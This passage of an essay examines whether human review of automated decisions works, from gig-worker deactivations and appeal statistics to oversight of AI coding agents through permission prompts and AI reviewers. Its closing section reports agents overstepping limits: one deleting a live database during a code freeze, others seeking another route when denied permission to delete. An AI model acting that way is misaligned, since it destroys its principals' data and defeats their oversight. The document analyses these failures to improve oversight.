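*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that American state agencies using algorithms failed to tell people that a decision had been made, to explain it properly or to say how to appeal. Software could send most of this information automatically. According to the Fair Work Center's *Deactivation resources*, workers in Seattle may also ask the app company for its proof, and are entitled to reinstatement with back pay if the company can't justify the deactivation.

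### Evidence from outside the system

The refunds had helped produce the score, so they did not corroborate it. If Asha had counted them again, she would have treated one set of complaints as two separate reasons to think Marta was a thief.

She phoned the front desk at Harbour Court, a block of flats. Its log book listed both bags on the right evenings. The customer at Mill Lane didn't return her call. Location data showed that Marta's phone had stayed outside that house for 50 seconds, long enough to leave a bag but not proof that she had.

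The Commission treated a similar record in the same way. In an earlier complaint against Khan, a customer said he had offered her money for a kiss and wouldn't leave. Data showed that he spent an unusually long time near her door, about five minutes. Sloan accepted that this supported her account but noted that it didn't show what anyone had said. Uber Eats had also never given Khan a chance to comment on the data.

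Companies sometimes keep a system's conclusion but not the readings behind it. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a case in which Uber said a driver had done 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone. The commissioner would not accept Uber's figures without adequate raw driving data. Storing the readings costs little and lets someone independent of the company check them.

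This step takes the most time, especially if the reviewer must wait for people to call back. It goes wrong when a reviewer looks only for evidence that could confirm the flag. One sign of this is that every item in the file comes from the fraud system or dates from before the flag, and both were true of Neil's file.

### Hearing the driver

The hearing and the search for evidence overlapped, because Asha had learned about the front desk from Marta. On the phone, Marta explained that the building's staff take in deliveries and that the app's map shows the building's entrance at a back gate, well away from the desk. She also admitted pressing "Delivered" at a red light on the way to Mill Lane so the app would offer her next job sooner.

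A form with a small text box would probably have missed some of this. An organiser with Drivers Union Oregon told the reporters who wrote about Chicago that appealing through an app is particularly hard for drivers whose first language isn't English. Lyft says it phones drivers as part of its investigations, and Uber says people review every appeal. But a driver can exchange messages with people without getting a hearing. Collins describes an Amazon Flex driver, Stephen Normandin, who appealed and got a series of emails, each signed with a different name, but never spoke to anyone live.

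Before drawing any conclusion from a person's reply, reviewers should check that the person understood the accusation. Under the original version of the Australian code, a company could treat a customer's complaint as established if it would justify deactivation and the worker's reply didn't adequately address it. A driver who received a vague notice could therefore lose by defending himself against the wrong accusation.

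The file should show what the driver said and what the reviewer did about it. The order of events is also revealing. The day before anyone phoned Khan, Uber Eats wrote to the second person to complain about him that such behaviour "will not be tolerated" and refunded her.

### What the evidence proves

If a score of 0.91 is well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 accounts with that score are fraudulent, which meets the "more likely than not" standard of anything above 0.5. But if the company closed 400 such accounts on the score alone, it would shut out about 36 honest drivers, with no way to tell which ones they were.

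The 91% may also be too high. If the company counted every past case that Neil marked "Fraud confirmed" as fraud, it was partly checking the software against its own recommendations. The software had also calculated Marta's score without the log book, so the score was out of date once Asha had seen it.

The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do. Asha's company required clear and convincing evidence to close an account, but only a balance of probabilities to issue a warning. Australian tribunals apply the balance of probabilities in all cases but are slower to find serious misconduct proved. Sloan accepted the complaint about the kiss, "very much on balance", because the customer had answered follow-up questions consistently and had no history of doubtful complaints, and because the location data fitted the complaint. He rejected the complaint about personal questions,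 which rested on a single message. The company had sent that customer one standard invitation to add more, and there was no evidence that the customer replied or that the company tried to check the complaint in any other way.

Asha found no proof of theft, but she did find that Marta had pressed the button early at Mill Lane. She wrote this down before looking at the score of 0.91. The experiments on judging first give little reason to think that this protects a reviewer from deferring to the machine, but it leaves an independent opinion on record. When this step fails, the record usually shows a conclusion that goes further than the evidence, such as "Fraud confirmed" with only a score to support it.

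### Like cases and a fitting penalty

Asha searched for other drivers who had pressed "Delivered" early. Nearly all had received a written warning the first time.

The reviewer should compare people who did the same thing. Closing every account above 0.90 applies the score consistently but treats a driver who stole thirty meals the same as one whose customers live behind a badly placed map pin. Past decisions can also be a poor guide if earlier reviewers approved whatever the software recommended. Drivers the software never flags may be doing the same thing, so the company should occasionally check some of them too. If a file mentions no comparable cases, or the decision departs from them without explanation, the reviewer probably skipped the comparison.

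Marta got a written warning, which Neil could not have given her because his screen only let him close the account or leave it alone. With only those options, a reviewer who finds a small offence must either ignore it or punish it far too heavily. Sloan wrote that even if Khan had asked the personal questions, doing so would not have warranted deactivation. If every proven offence in a file leads to the same penalty, that suggests nobody considered what the penalty should be.

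Clearing someone also takes work. The Australian code requires a company that restores a worker's account to give back the same access and at least the same ranking. Asha also had the fraud team correct the map pin and remove the theft flag from Marta's record, because the same mistake might otherwise have raised Marta's next score.

### Reasons for agreeing

Asha wrote: "Both Harbour Court orders are in the front desk's log. At Mill Lane the driver admits pressing 'Delivered' early, but nothing shows she kept the order. Written warning, as in similar cases." She would have filled in the same form, and written as much, if she had closed the account. A company that asks for reasons only when reviewers override the software has no evidence of why they agreed with it in other cases.

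A useful reason names a fact that the reviewer checked. Formulaic reasons don't do this, and they are easy to spot when the same sentence appears in two hundred files. Reasons can also arrive too late. Uber Eats decided to deactivate Ayyub on 3 June 2025 but didn't tell him until 8 July, and the appeal panel found that this delay also broke the code.

### Four hundred cases a day

Neil rushed because he had 400 cases to clear in a seven-hour day, not because he was lazy. That left 63 seconds for each case if he took no breaks. At Asha's pace, the same cases would take about 333 hours, so finishing them in one day would require 48 reviewers.

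Few companies would hire 48, but few of the 400 cases need 50 minutes. Suppose the company sorts them by how much harm a wrong decision would do:

| Decision | Cases | Minutes for each review | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Delaying a payment for a day or two | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Refusing a small fee or bonus | 374, of which the reviewer samples 10 | 2 | 20 |

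That comes to 420 minutes, or one person's working day. The result depends on the mix, which is invented. With 20 closures instead of six, the company would need nearly three reviewers.

The 364 cases that nobody reviews remain automated decisions, and the company should say so and offer an appeal. Their consequences also have to stay small. Ayyub lost his account over accumulated thumbs-down ratings, and Amazon warehouse workers lost their jobs over the number of warnings they had received. When minor decisions add up to a dismissal, the person reviewing the dismissal has to check those decisions too.

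Sorting cases by the software's confidence would be a mistake, because it would give the least attention to people like Marta, whose scores are high. Some appeal systems exclude serious accusations. Uber's agreement with Washington State lets drivers appeal if they lose access for three days or more. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* says the agreement affects about 35,000 drivers. If the two sides can't settle informally within 30 days, Uber has to show just cause in a process that provides for an outside party to resolve the dispute. But the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries lists fraud among the grounds that drivers cannot appeal, along with assault, harassment and drunk driving, so Marta would have had no appeal. Sparing victims another ordeal is a reason to handle assault cases differently, but it hardly applies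 when the alleged victim is the company.

### Objections

Companies object that this process is too slow, and Uber argues that it is also dangerous. In the speeding case, three passengers had complained about a driver within four months, and one said he texted and used YouTube while driving. The commissioner ordered Uber to reinstate him, partly because none of the passengers testified. Uber has appealed. Its head of safety, whom So quotes, said companies need to be free to respond to genuine reports and to "patterns of concerning behaviour".

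Suspension with pay solves part of this, since it keeps the driver off the road during the investigation. Uber could also have fixed two weaknesses in its case by producing more raw data and telling the driver more about the complaints. The passengers' absence is harder to fix. Lyft, too, argues that complainants shouldn't have to testify. In Khan's case, written answers to follow-up questions were enough to prove one complaint, so live testimony isn't always necessary. But some people won't answer, and a demanding standard of proof will sometimes put a dangerous driver back to work. Where lives are at risk, a company could reasonably accept weaker proof for restricting an account than for closing it permanently.

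Human judgement is also inconsistent. Minnesota's arbitrators differed noticeably in how often they upheld dismissals, and two reviewers might disagree about Marta's warning. In *Should we ban automated decision-making?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) asks whether a legal right to a human decision should exist. For some decisions it probably adds little. If a driver's licence has expired, software can block the account, and a person is needed only when the driver says the record is wrong. But consistency doesn't help when the facts are wrong. Software would have misread every delivery to Harbour Court in the same way. Comparing similar cases and writing down reasons should reduce the variation between reviewers, but won't remove it.

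The objection about predictions is the hardest to answer. If Marta's score had meant she was likely to steal in the next month, there would have been no date, order or act for her to explain. In that case the company shouldn't punish her, but it could use the score to decide whose deliveries need a code at the door, a precaution that takes an honest driver a few seconds.

A lender can't avoid prediction so easily, because it has to judge whether the applicant will repay. The closest equivalent to a charge is the list of facts that counted against the applicant. Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that lists the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, such as a lower card balance. They distinguish this advice from a way to contest the decision, because the advice assumes that the refusal was correct. An applicant also needs a way to say that the balance belongs to someone else.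 The reviewer can check that, and can consider whether the fact has any sensible connection with repaying a loan. The reviewer can't tell from a single file whether the model gives card balances the right weight.

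## How to tell whether the review works

A colleague could use Asha's notes to check how she handled Marta's case. Checking whether the company's reviewers as a group catch the software's mistakes takes figures from many cases. The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, but it shows very little on its own.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

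The override rate depends on three other numbers:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of automated decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 9,600 are right and 400 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong decisions and overrides 1% of the right ones. A careless reviewer catches 10% of the wrong decisions and overrides 3.9% of the right ones.

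| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 320 | 40 | 0 |
| Right decisions changed | 96 | 374 | 0 |
| Total changes | 416 | 414 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 176 | 734 | 400 |

Both reviewers override about 4% of decisions. The first removes more than half of the mistakes, while the second leaves the company with far more mistakes than it would have had without review.

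A review reduces mistakes only if the reviewer corrects more than they introduce. In this example there are 24 right decisions for every wrong one, so the catch rate has to be more than 24 times the false override rate. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes adds more than they remove once their false override rate passes 3.3%. If the software improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, that limit falls to 0.8%.

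Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the careful reviewer's 96 bad changes were all small claims that the insurer paid but could have refused, most people would accept them if it meant 320 patients got what they were owed.

The override rate alone is an ambiguous measure of whether review works. A low rate can mean that reviewers aren't paying attention or that the software is good. A high rate can mean that the software is bad or that the reviewers have poor judgment, like some of the judges in Green's survey. The rate may fall because the software has improved or because reviewers have given up.

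The override rate is more useful once someone has measured how often the software is wrong, because it then limits the share of mistakes reviewers could have caught. If 4% of decisions are wrong and reviewers change only 0.5%, they have caught at most one mistake in eight. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This holds only if the reviewer has seen enough cases. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer who sees 500 has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes.

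Allegheny County's child-welfare tool is a rare case in which outsiders could separate the parts of the formula. Call workers overrode about 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of those that came only from the technical fault, so their catch rate for that kind of mistake was 43%. They must have overridden a little under 34% of the other labels, though some of those overrides were probably right. De-Arteaga's team could calculate the catch rate only because they had the correct scores to compare with the faulty ones.

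### Few people appeal

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. Its weakness is different from the override rate's, because people choose whether to appeal and the decisions they appeal may not represent the rest.

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before a treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the ones appealed.

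On appeal, the insurers overturned about 9% of all their refusals and upheld about 2%. Nobody challenged the rest. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere between 9% and 98%, so the overturn rate of about four in five among appealed refusals can't be applied to all of them.

The people who appeal may have the strongest cases, or a doctor's office willing to do the paperwork. Others with equally good cases may be too ill to appeal. KFF also points out that an overturned refusal was not necessarily a mistake when the insurer made it, because the first request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later. The figures cover all refusals, whether software or a nurse first proposed them.

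The differences between insurers are even harder to interpret. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene overturned 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed. Centene may refuse too much, or it may take appeals more seriously. If a regulator ranked insurers by reversal rate and treated lower rates as better, Centene could easily improve its position by rejecting more appeals.

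The newest figures, for 2025, have another gap because the government requires insurers in several programmes to publish their reversal rates but not how many people appealed. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals. The fall from 80.7% doesn't show that anything changed, since the newer figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests and weights each insurer by membership.

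The reversal rate was lower in Medicaid plans (47%), which cover people with low incomes, and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely the first time someone appeals. If so, the higher reversal rate in Medicare Advantage is partly a sign that insurers there review appeals better.

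In the spring of 2020, YouTube had fewer human moderators at work because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. That August, the company reported that users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and that the share of appealed videos it restored had risen from 25% in the first quarter to 50% in the second. A change like this within one company is better evidence than a single rate, because most of the reasons people do or don't appeal stay the same. But YouTube had also put extra staff on appeals, so some of the rise may have come from better reviewing. The figures are also more than six years old.

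### The drivers' numbers

For people who work through apps, the published reversal rates run from almost nothing to almost everything.

In October 2025 the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed the New York Taxi Workers Alliance's survey of 341 deactivated drivers. Work-Bites reported that 95% of those who had appealed to Uber were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, a rival group that Uber partly funds, called the data erroneous and said it had got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated the year before. In Canada, Uber (2026) published results for cases that the union UFCW had filed for drivers and couriers. In Seattle, the Drivers Union ran a city-funded centre that represented drivers until the state took over. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* gives the centre's results.

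| Who handled or counted the appeals | Cases | Share who regained access |
|---|---|---|
| New York survey, appeals to Uber | 154 | 5% |
| New York survey, appeals to Lyft | 86 | 2% |
| Independent Drivers Guild, New York, 2024 | Over 4,000 reinstated | 90% of cases opened |
| UFCW Canada, January 2022 to March 2026 | 5,128 | 23% |
| Drivers Union, Seattle, 2021 to 2023 | Drivers whom the union helped | About 80% |

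The two New York groups were probably counting different people. A driver who got his account back within a week has little reason to fill in a survey for deactivated drivers. The guild told Work-Bites that drivers often lose access over a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork, which they can fix by sending the document. Uber added that some of the guild's cases were more than a year old. The appeals panel that the guild runs with Uber also excludes drivers accused of theft or assault, according to *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025), and those drivers are the least likely to win.

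Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, or about 1,500 people by Work-Bites' estimate. That pace would amount to about 3,000 a year, fewer than the number of drivers the guild says it got reinstated in 2024. Unless Uber permanently deactivated many more people that year, most of the guild's successes must have involved temporary blocks, old cases or Lyft drivers. The 90% figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether an appeal helps a driver whom a passenger has accused.

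Two figures from Chicago use a different denominator, so they can't sensibly be compared with the guild's 90%. The 3.5% of deactivated drivers who got back on the apps is a share of everyone removed, including people who never appealed. NBC Chicago calculated a similar figure, 3.7%, for drivers who had their licences restored over five years, using city records that students and reporters at DePaul University obtained.

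Companies also publish figures that can be mistaken for reversal rates. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Josh Gold, Senior Director of Public Policy & Communications* (2024), Uber resolved 95% of disputed deactivations within 72 hours. An appeal that Uber rejects after ten minutes counts as resolved, so this figure doesn't show how often Uber reversed a deactivation. Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver’s Seat* (2026), a post about its appeals process, doesn't give the number of appeals or reversals.

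A company can keep a reversal off an outside body's record by reversing its own decision before that body rules. Uber deactivated the Australian driver Mohammad Hotak on 8 April 2025, and he applied to the Fair Work Commission 16 days later. Uber voluntarily reactivated him before the ruling in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), but he continued the case and won an order for lost pay. In an opinion piece for OwnerDriver, a transport magazine, his union alleges that Uber has reactivated many other drivers to avoid scrutiny. The union gives no count, and early settlement also gets drivers back to work sooner. Still, anyone calculating a reversal rate should list settled cases separately, because otherwise the rate will mainly reflect cases the company expected to win.

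### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers' catch rate is to mix seeded errors into their ordinary work. These are cases the software is known to have got wrong.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%, which roughly means that true rates in that range fit the result. That is enough to distinguish this team from the careless reviewer above, who catches 10%, but catching 33 next quarter wouldn't show that the team had improved. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take nearly 400 seeds. With 50 seeds spread over ten people, you also learn almost nothing about any one reviewer.

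A reviewer could score perfectly by overriding everything, so the test must also include cases the software got right. It needs many of these cases because false overrides are rare. Among 300 of these cases, the careful reviewer would wrongly change about three and the careless one about 12.

The harder problem is choosing mistakes that resemble the software's own. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, for the software and the reviewer alike:

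| | Cases | Software's mistakes | Share the reviewer misses | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 350 | 90% | 315 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 80% | 320 |

If the manager takes half the seeded mistakes from easy cases and half from hard ones, the reviewer will catch 50% of them. But the reviewer catches only 20% of the software's real mistakes, because most of those are in hard cases. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the software's mistakes that the reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded mistakes that the reviewer misses. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is no worse at catching the software's mistakes than the seeded ones, and a higher ratio means the reviewer and the software tend to fail on the same cases. The idea comes from research on software reliability in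 the 1980s. Ghanem reports no experiment with it on human reviewers, so no particular value can be assumed to be good enough.

Real past mistakes therefore make better seeds than invented ones, though they are biased toward the kinds of mistakes that people catch. Marta's case would be a good seed in one respect, because the score of 0.91 was convincing and wrong. But a phone call to a front desk cleared her. A seeded file can include a log book, but the test can't reproduce such a call unless the company has one person play the driver and another play someone at the building. Most seeds will therefore test only whether reviewers read the evidence they are given, not whether they look for more.

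Reviewing fifty seeds at five minutes each takes a little over four hours, plus the time to prepare them. At Asha's pace of 50 minutes each, it takes about 42 hours. The company must tell reviewers that it uses seeds, but not which cases they are, and must make sure that a missed seed never results in a letter to a real customer. It should also remove the names from old files. If managers punish reviewers for each missed seed, they will start overriding decisions they have no real doubts about, and some of those overrides will harm real customers.

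Seeded test cases are easy to game. Managers can choose obvious ones or warn the team which week to pay attention. Reviewers can learn to recognise a seeded case by an account with no history, and tell each other. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly. It would also help if somebody outside the reviewers' department chose them.

### A blind second review

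Seeds measure how well reviewers catch planted mistakes. To find the real mistakes reviewers missed, an organisation has to recheck decisions they approved. A second reviewer takes a random sample of those decisions and decides each case anew, without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's.

Having a second reviewer check a random sample of approvals can distinguish the two reviewers in the first table. The careful reviewer approved 9,584 decisions, 80 of them (0.8%) wrongly. The careless reviewer approved about the same number, 3.8% of them wrongly. In a random sample of 500 approvals, a perfect second reviewer would find about four mistakes by the careful reviewer and 19 by the careless one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

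Checking overrides is even quicker. About 77 of every 100 changes the careful reviewer made were right, compared with about 10 of every 100 for the careless reviewer. An organisation with few resources could learn a lot by re-examining 50 overrides. It would still have to sample approvals, because a reviewer who corrects only the most obvious mistakes will have an excellent record on overrides but miss all the other mistakes. With both samples, the organisation can estimate all three numbers in the formula.

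The second reviewer will make mistakes too. If she wrongly disagrees with 2% of correct decisions, a sample of 500 approvals will produce about ten false alarms, more than the number of real mistakes the careful reviewer missed. A third person therefore needs to examine the disagreements, and should ideally hear from the affected person too. Mistakes that both reviewers miss stay hidden. If the file records that a customer's dinner never arrived and the second reviewer sees only the file, she too will think Marta probably stole it.

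Five hundred second reviews take about 42 hours at five minutes each and about 417 hours at 50 minutes each. The company can save money by sampling more heavily where mistakes do the most damage, as long as it adjusts for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall rate.

If a second review finds that someone wrongly lost an account or a benefit, the organisation has to put it right, including any lost pay, even if that person never complained. It should also look for others in the same position. These duties give managers a reason to keep the sample small or to find no mistakes in it. They can do this by leaving out awkward categories, sending the sample to a colleague of the first reviewer, or leaving the first reviewer's signature in the file. Someone outside the department should therefore draw the sample.

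### Time spent, and minds changed

Review time is easy to record, and a very short time, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, shows that no real review took place. A longer time doesn't show that one did, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case may have read everything or left it open while doing something else.

Review time has to count only the time someone spends examining a case. KFF found that insurers typically answered an ordinary request for treatment within about a day, but that figure includes hours in a queue and doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the request. The spread of review times matters more than the average, because a reviewer who spends two seconds on each of nine cases and ten minutes on the tenth still averages about a minute per case.

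If a company sets a minimum review time, reviewers can open a case and wait. A log of which records they opened is harder to fake, though they can open records without reading them. Logging every click is also the kind of monitoring that Amazon's warehouse workers complained about, so the company should use the data to ask questions and argue for more staff, not to discipline anyone.

If reviewers record an answer before they see the software's, the organisation can use these records to count how often the two differ and how often the reviewer then switches to the software's answer. These counts would have revealed the problem in the heart-sound trial. Ghanem suggests tracking the share of decisions for which the reviewer recorded an answer first, as well as the rate of disagreement. Reviewers can make the measure unreliable by looking at the software's answer early or entering a guess they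 don't mean.

### Better than no review?

All these measures concern the reviewer, but an organisation ultimately needs to know whether its final decisions are better than the software's would have been alone.

The textbook method is to randomly assign cases to either a reviewer or the software alone, then have independent judges grade the decisions. With the numbers in the first table, each group would need roughly 900 graded cases to give a good chance of detecting the careful reviewer's reduction in the error rate from 4% to 1.8%. Such an experiment seems acceptable for delaying a small bonus by a day, but not for closing accounts. It may be illegal where the law requires a human to decide.

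An organisation can usually test whether review improves decisions without denying anyone a review, because it already has the software's recommendation and the reviewer's final decision for every case. Independent judges can grade both for a random sample of cases, without knowing which came from the software and which from the reviewer. This comparison does not measure every effect that review might have, such as making developers more careful because someone will check their software.

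It is often impossible to grade reviewers' decisions by what happened later. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it judged its reviewers by defaults alone, refusing more applicants would always look like an improvement. A platform that counted complaints could improve its score by making it harder to complain.

### What an auditor should ask to see

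Seattle has required app companies to send it aggregated reports every quarter since July 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The office's reporting guide covers statistics on each category of deactivation, legal actions and policy changes. The statistics could show that one company deactivates far more people than another for the same conduct, but not whether those people did what they were accused of. The office may not begin investigating whether companies had a permissible reason until June 2027.

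An auditor needs individual cases. The most useful things to request are:

- a log of every decision, including the software's output, the reviewer's first and final answers, the time spent and the records opened;
- the software's measured error rate, with an account of who measured it and how;
- the results of every seeded test, including the bad ones, and the seeds themselves;
- a random sample of approvals and another of overrides, which the auditor should draw from the log;
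- the number of decisions, appeals, reversals, settlements and withdrawals, by type of accusation;
- reviewers' targets, scorecards and reporting lines, and what became of the people who overrode most often;
- what the company did after it found a mistake, for that person and for others like them.

The auditor should also break these figures down by group. A review that catches 80% of mistakes overall might catch 90% of those that affect native English speakers and 40% of those that affect everyone else. Each group makes up only part of the sample, so this breakdown requires a larger sample, and the auditor should ask for the intervals as well as the percentages.

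*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI used in developing drugs, proposes that an organisation first rate a system's risk as if nobody were reviewing it. The organisation should then test the human review like any other safeguard before counting on it to lower that risk. An auditor who follows this rule would treat a company that has never tested its reviewers as having no review, even if its policy requires one.

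A perfect record calls for further checks. If reviewers caught all 50 planted errors, the errors may have been too easy to spot. If the second reviewer agreed with all 500 approvals, either the decisions were excellent or she could see the first reviewer's answers. The auditor can find out which by removing the signatures and scores from 20 of those cases and giving them to someone who has never worked for the company.

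## Applying the tests to the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An auditor can examine finished decisions from a log at leisure, but a person overseeing an agent may have only seconds to stop its next action. If that action is a decision about someone, such as closing a customer's account, the steps for reviewing such decisions still apply. Most agent actions look routine, such as deleting a file, but they can harm people nobody had considered.

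### How people oversee agents

People can set limits on an agent beforehand, approve its actions one at a time, watch it work and interrupt, or read a log afterwards. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used a mixture of these methods, and how closely they looked depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and how rushed they were.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines several of these methods. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within that restricted area, called a sandbox. To do anything outside the sandbox, it must prompt the user for approval. Users can answer each prompt, write a rule that always allows certain commands, or remove the restrictions. Since April 2026, they can also have a second AI model answer the prompts. OpenAI describes this in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not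 a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

In August, Anthropic made an AI reviewer the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans. As a result, many programmers now see an approval prompt only if they ask for one or the AI reviewer keeps refusing.

### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These approvals aren't necessarily rubber stamps, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan because they want a different design.

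Many users stop answering permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been set to go through automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run, whatever it contains.

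Experienced users delegate more, but they also interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

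That is plausible, but none of the five most common reasons for interrupting was to stop something dangerous. People mostly interrupted to supply missing technical information or because they found Claude slow or excessive. Like the override rate, the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

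The testers caught only six commands that the AI reviewer would have let through. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the AI reviewer alone to 89.6%. Having a person click through prompts as a second check would therefore have added almost nothing.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a real database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did well, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, since the stakes were the same throughout. The people who reached 50 prompts may, however, have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

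Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Amazon's objection

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued against constant approvals in June 2026. He said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start well, then do "an okay job", and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Jessica Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, reports that he compared them to nurses, who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after weeks of false ones. He would reserve human approval for cases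 where "you absolutely need it".

For everything else, Brandwine wants "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...*, each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that "this agent did this on behalf of Eric". The person who deployed an agent is responsible for any outage it causes. This gives people a reason to set sensible limits, but it doesn't stop an action that is already under way.

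Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident in which the company lost orders, linked to advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In response, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This is consistent with Brandwine's view if the engineers review few enough changes to have time to understand each one.

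### The agent as worker and as foreman

Daugherty's questions apply to an agent in two ways. Like the wire cleaner, an agent works under rules that somebody has to set. It also proposes actions that will hurt other people if it has the facts wrong, as a foreman does when he recommends a dismissal. In that second role, the questions protect the people the action would affect, so a reviewer doesn't owe a coding agent a hearing before turning down its request.

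Just as an employer has to show why a worker should be dismissed, whoever wants an agent to do something irreversible should have to show why the action is safe.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent finds a database called "customers_old" that holds 200,000 customers' records, reports that nothing has read it for 60 days, and asks to delete it. Tom, the programmer who set the task, sees a one-line command and two buttons. It is his sixty-first approval prompt of the afternoon, and he clicks "Allow".

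### Written limits

The shop should have decided before the task began that the agent could delete temporary files, but could not delete customer data without approval from Ines, who is in charge of that data. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a specification that lists what each agent may use and where it must pause for a person. Separate software enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on the agent's compliance.

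Enforcement matters because an agent can break a rule it has been given. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In response, the company behind the agent automatically separated test data from live data, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

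Brandwine has seen agents asked to upgrade a database become fixated on deleting and recreating it. Telling an agent that it lacks permission doesn't help, he says, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service works much better. Employers tell workers the rules in advance so that they can avoid breaking them, and an explanation can partly serve the same purpose for an agent, but the business running the agent should still withhold the password needed to delete the database.

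Daugherty's question about whether a rule is sensible also applies to limits on agents. If the limits interrupt people over harmless actions, people may turn them off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frustrated Codex users switch to unrestricted access, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

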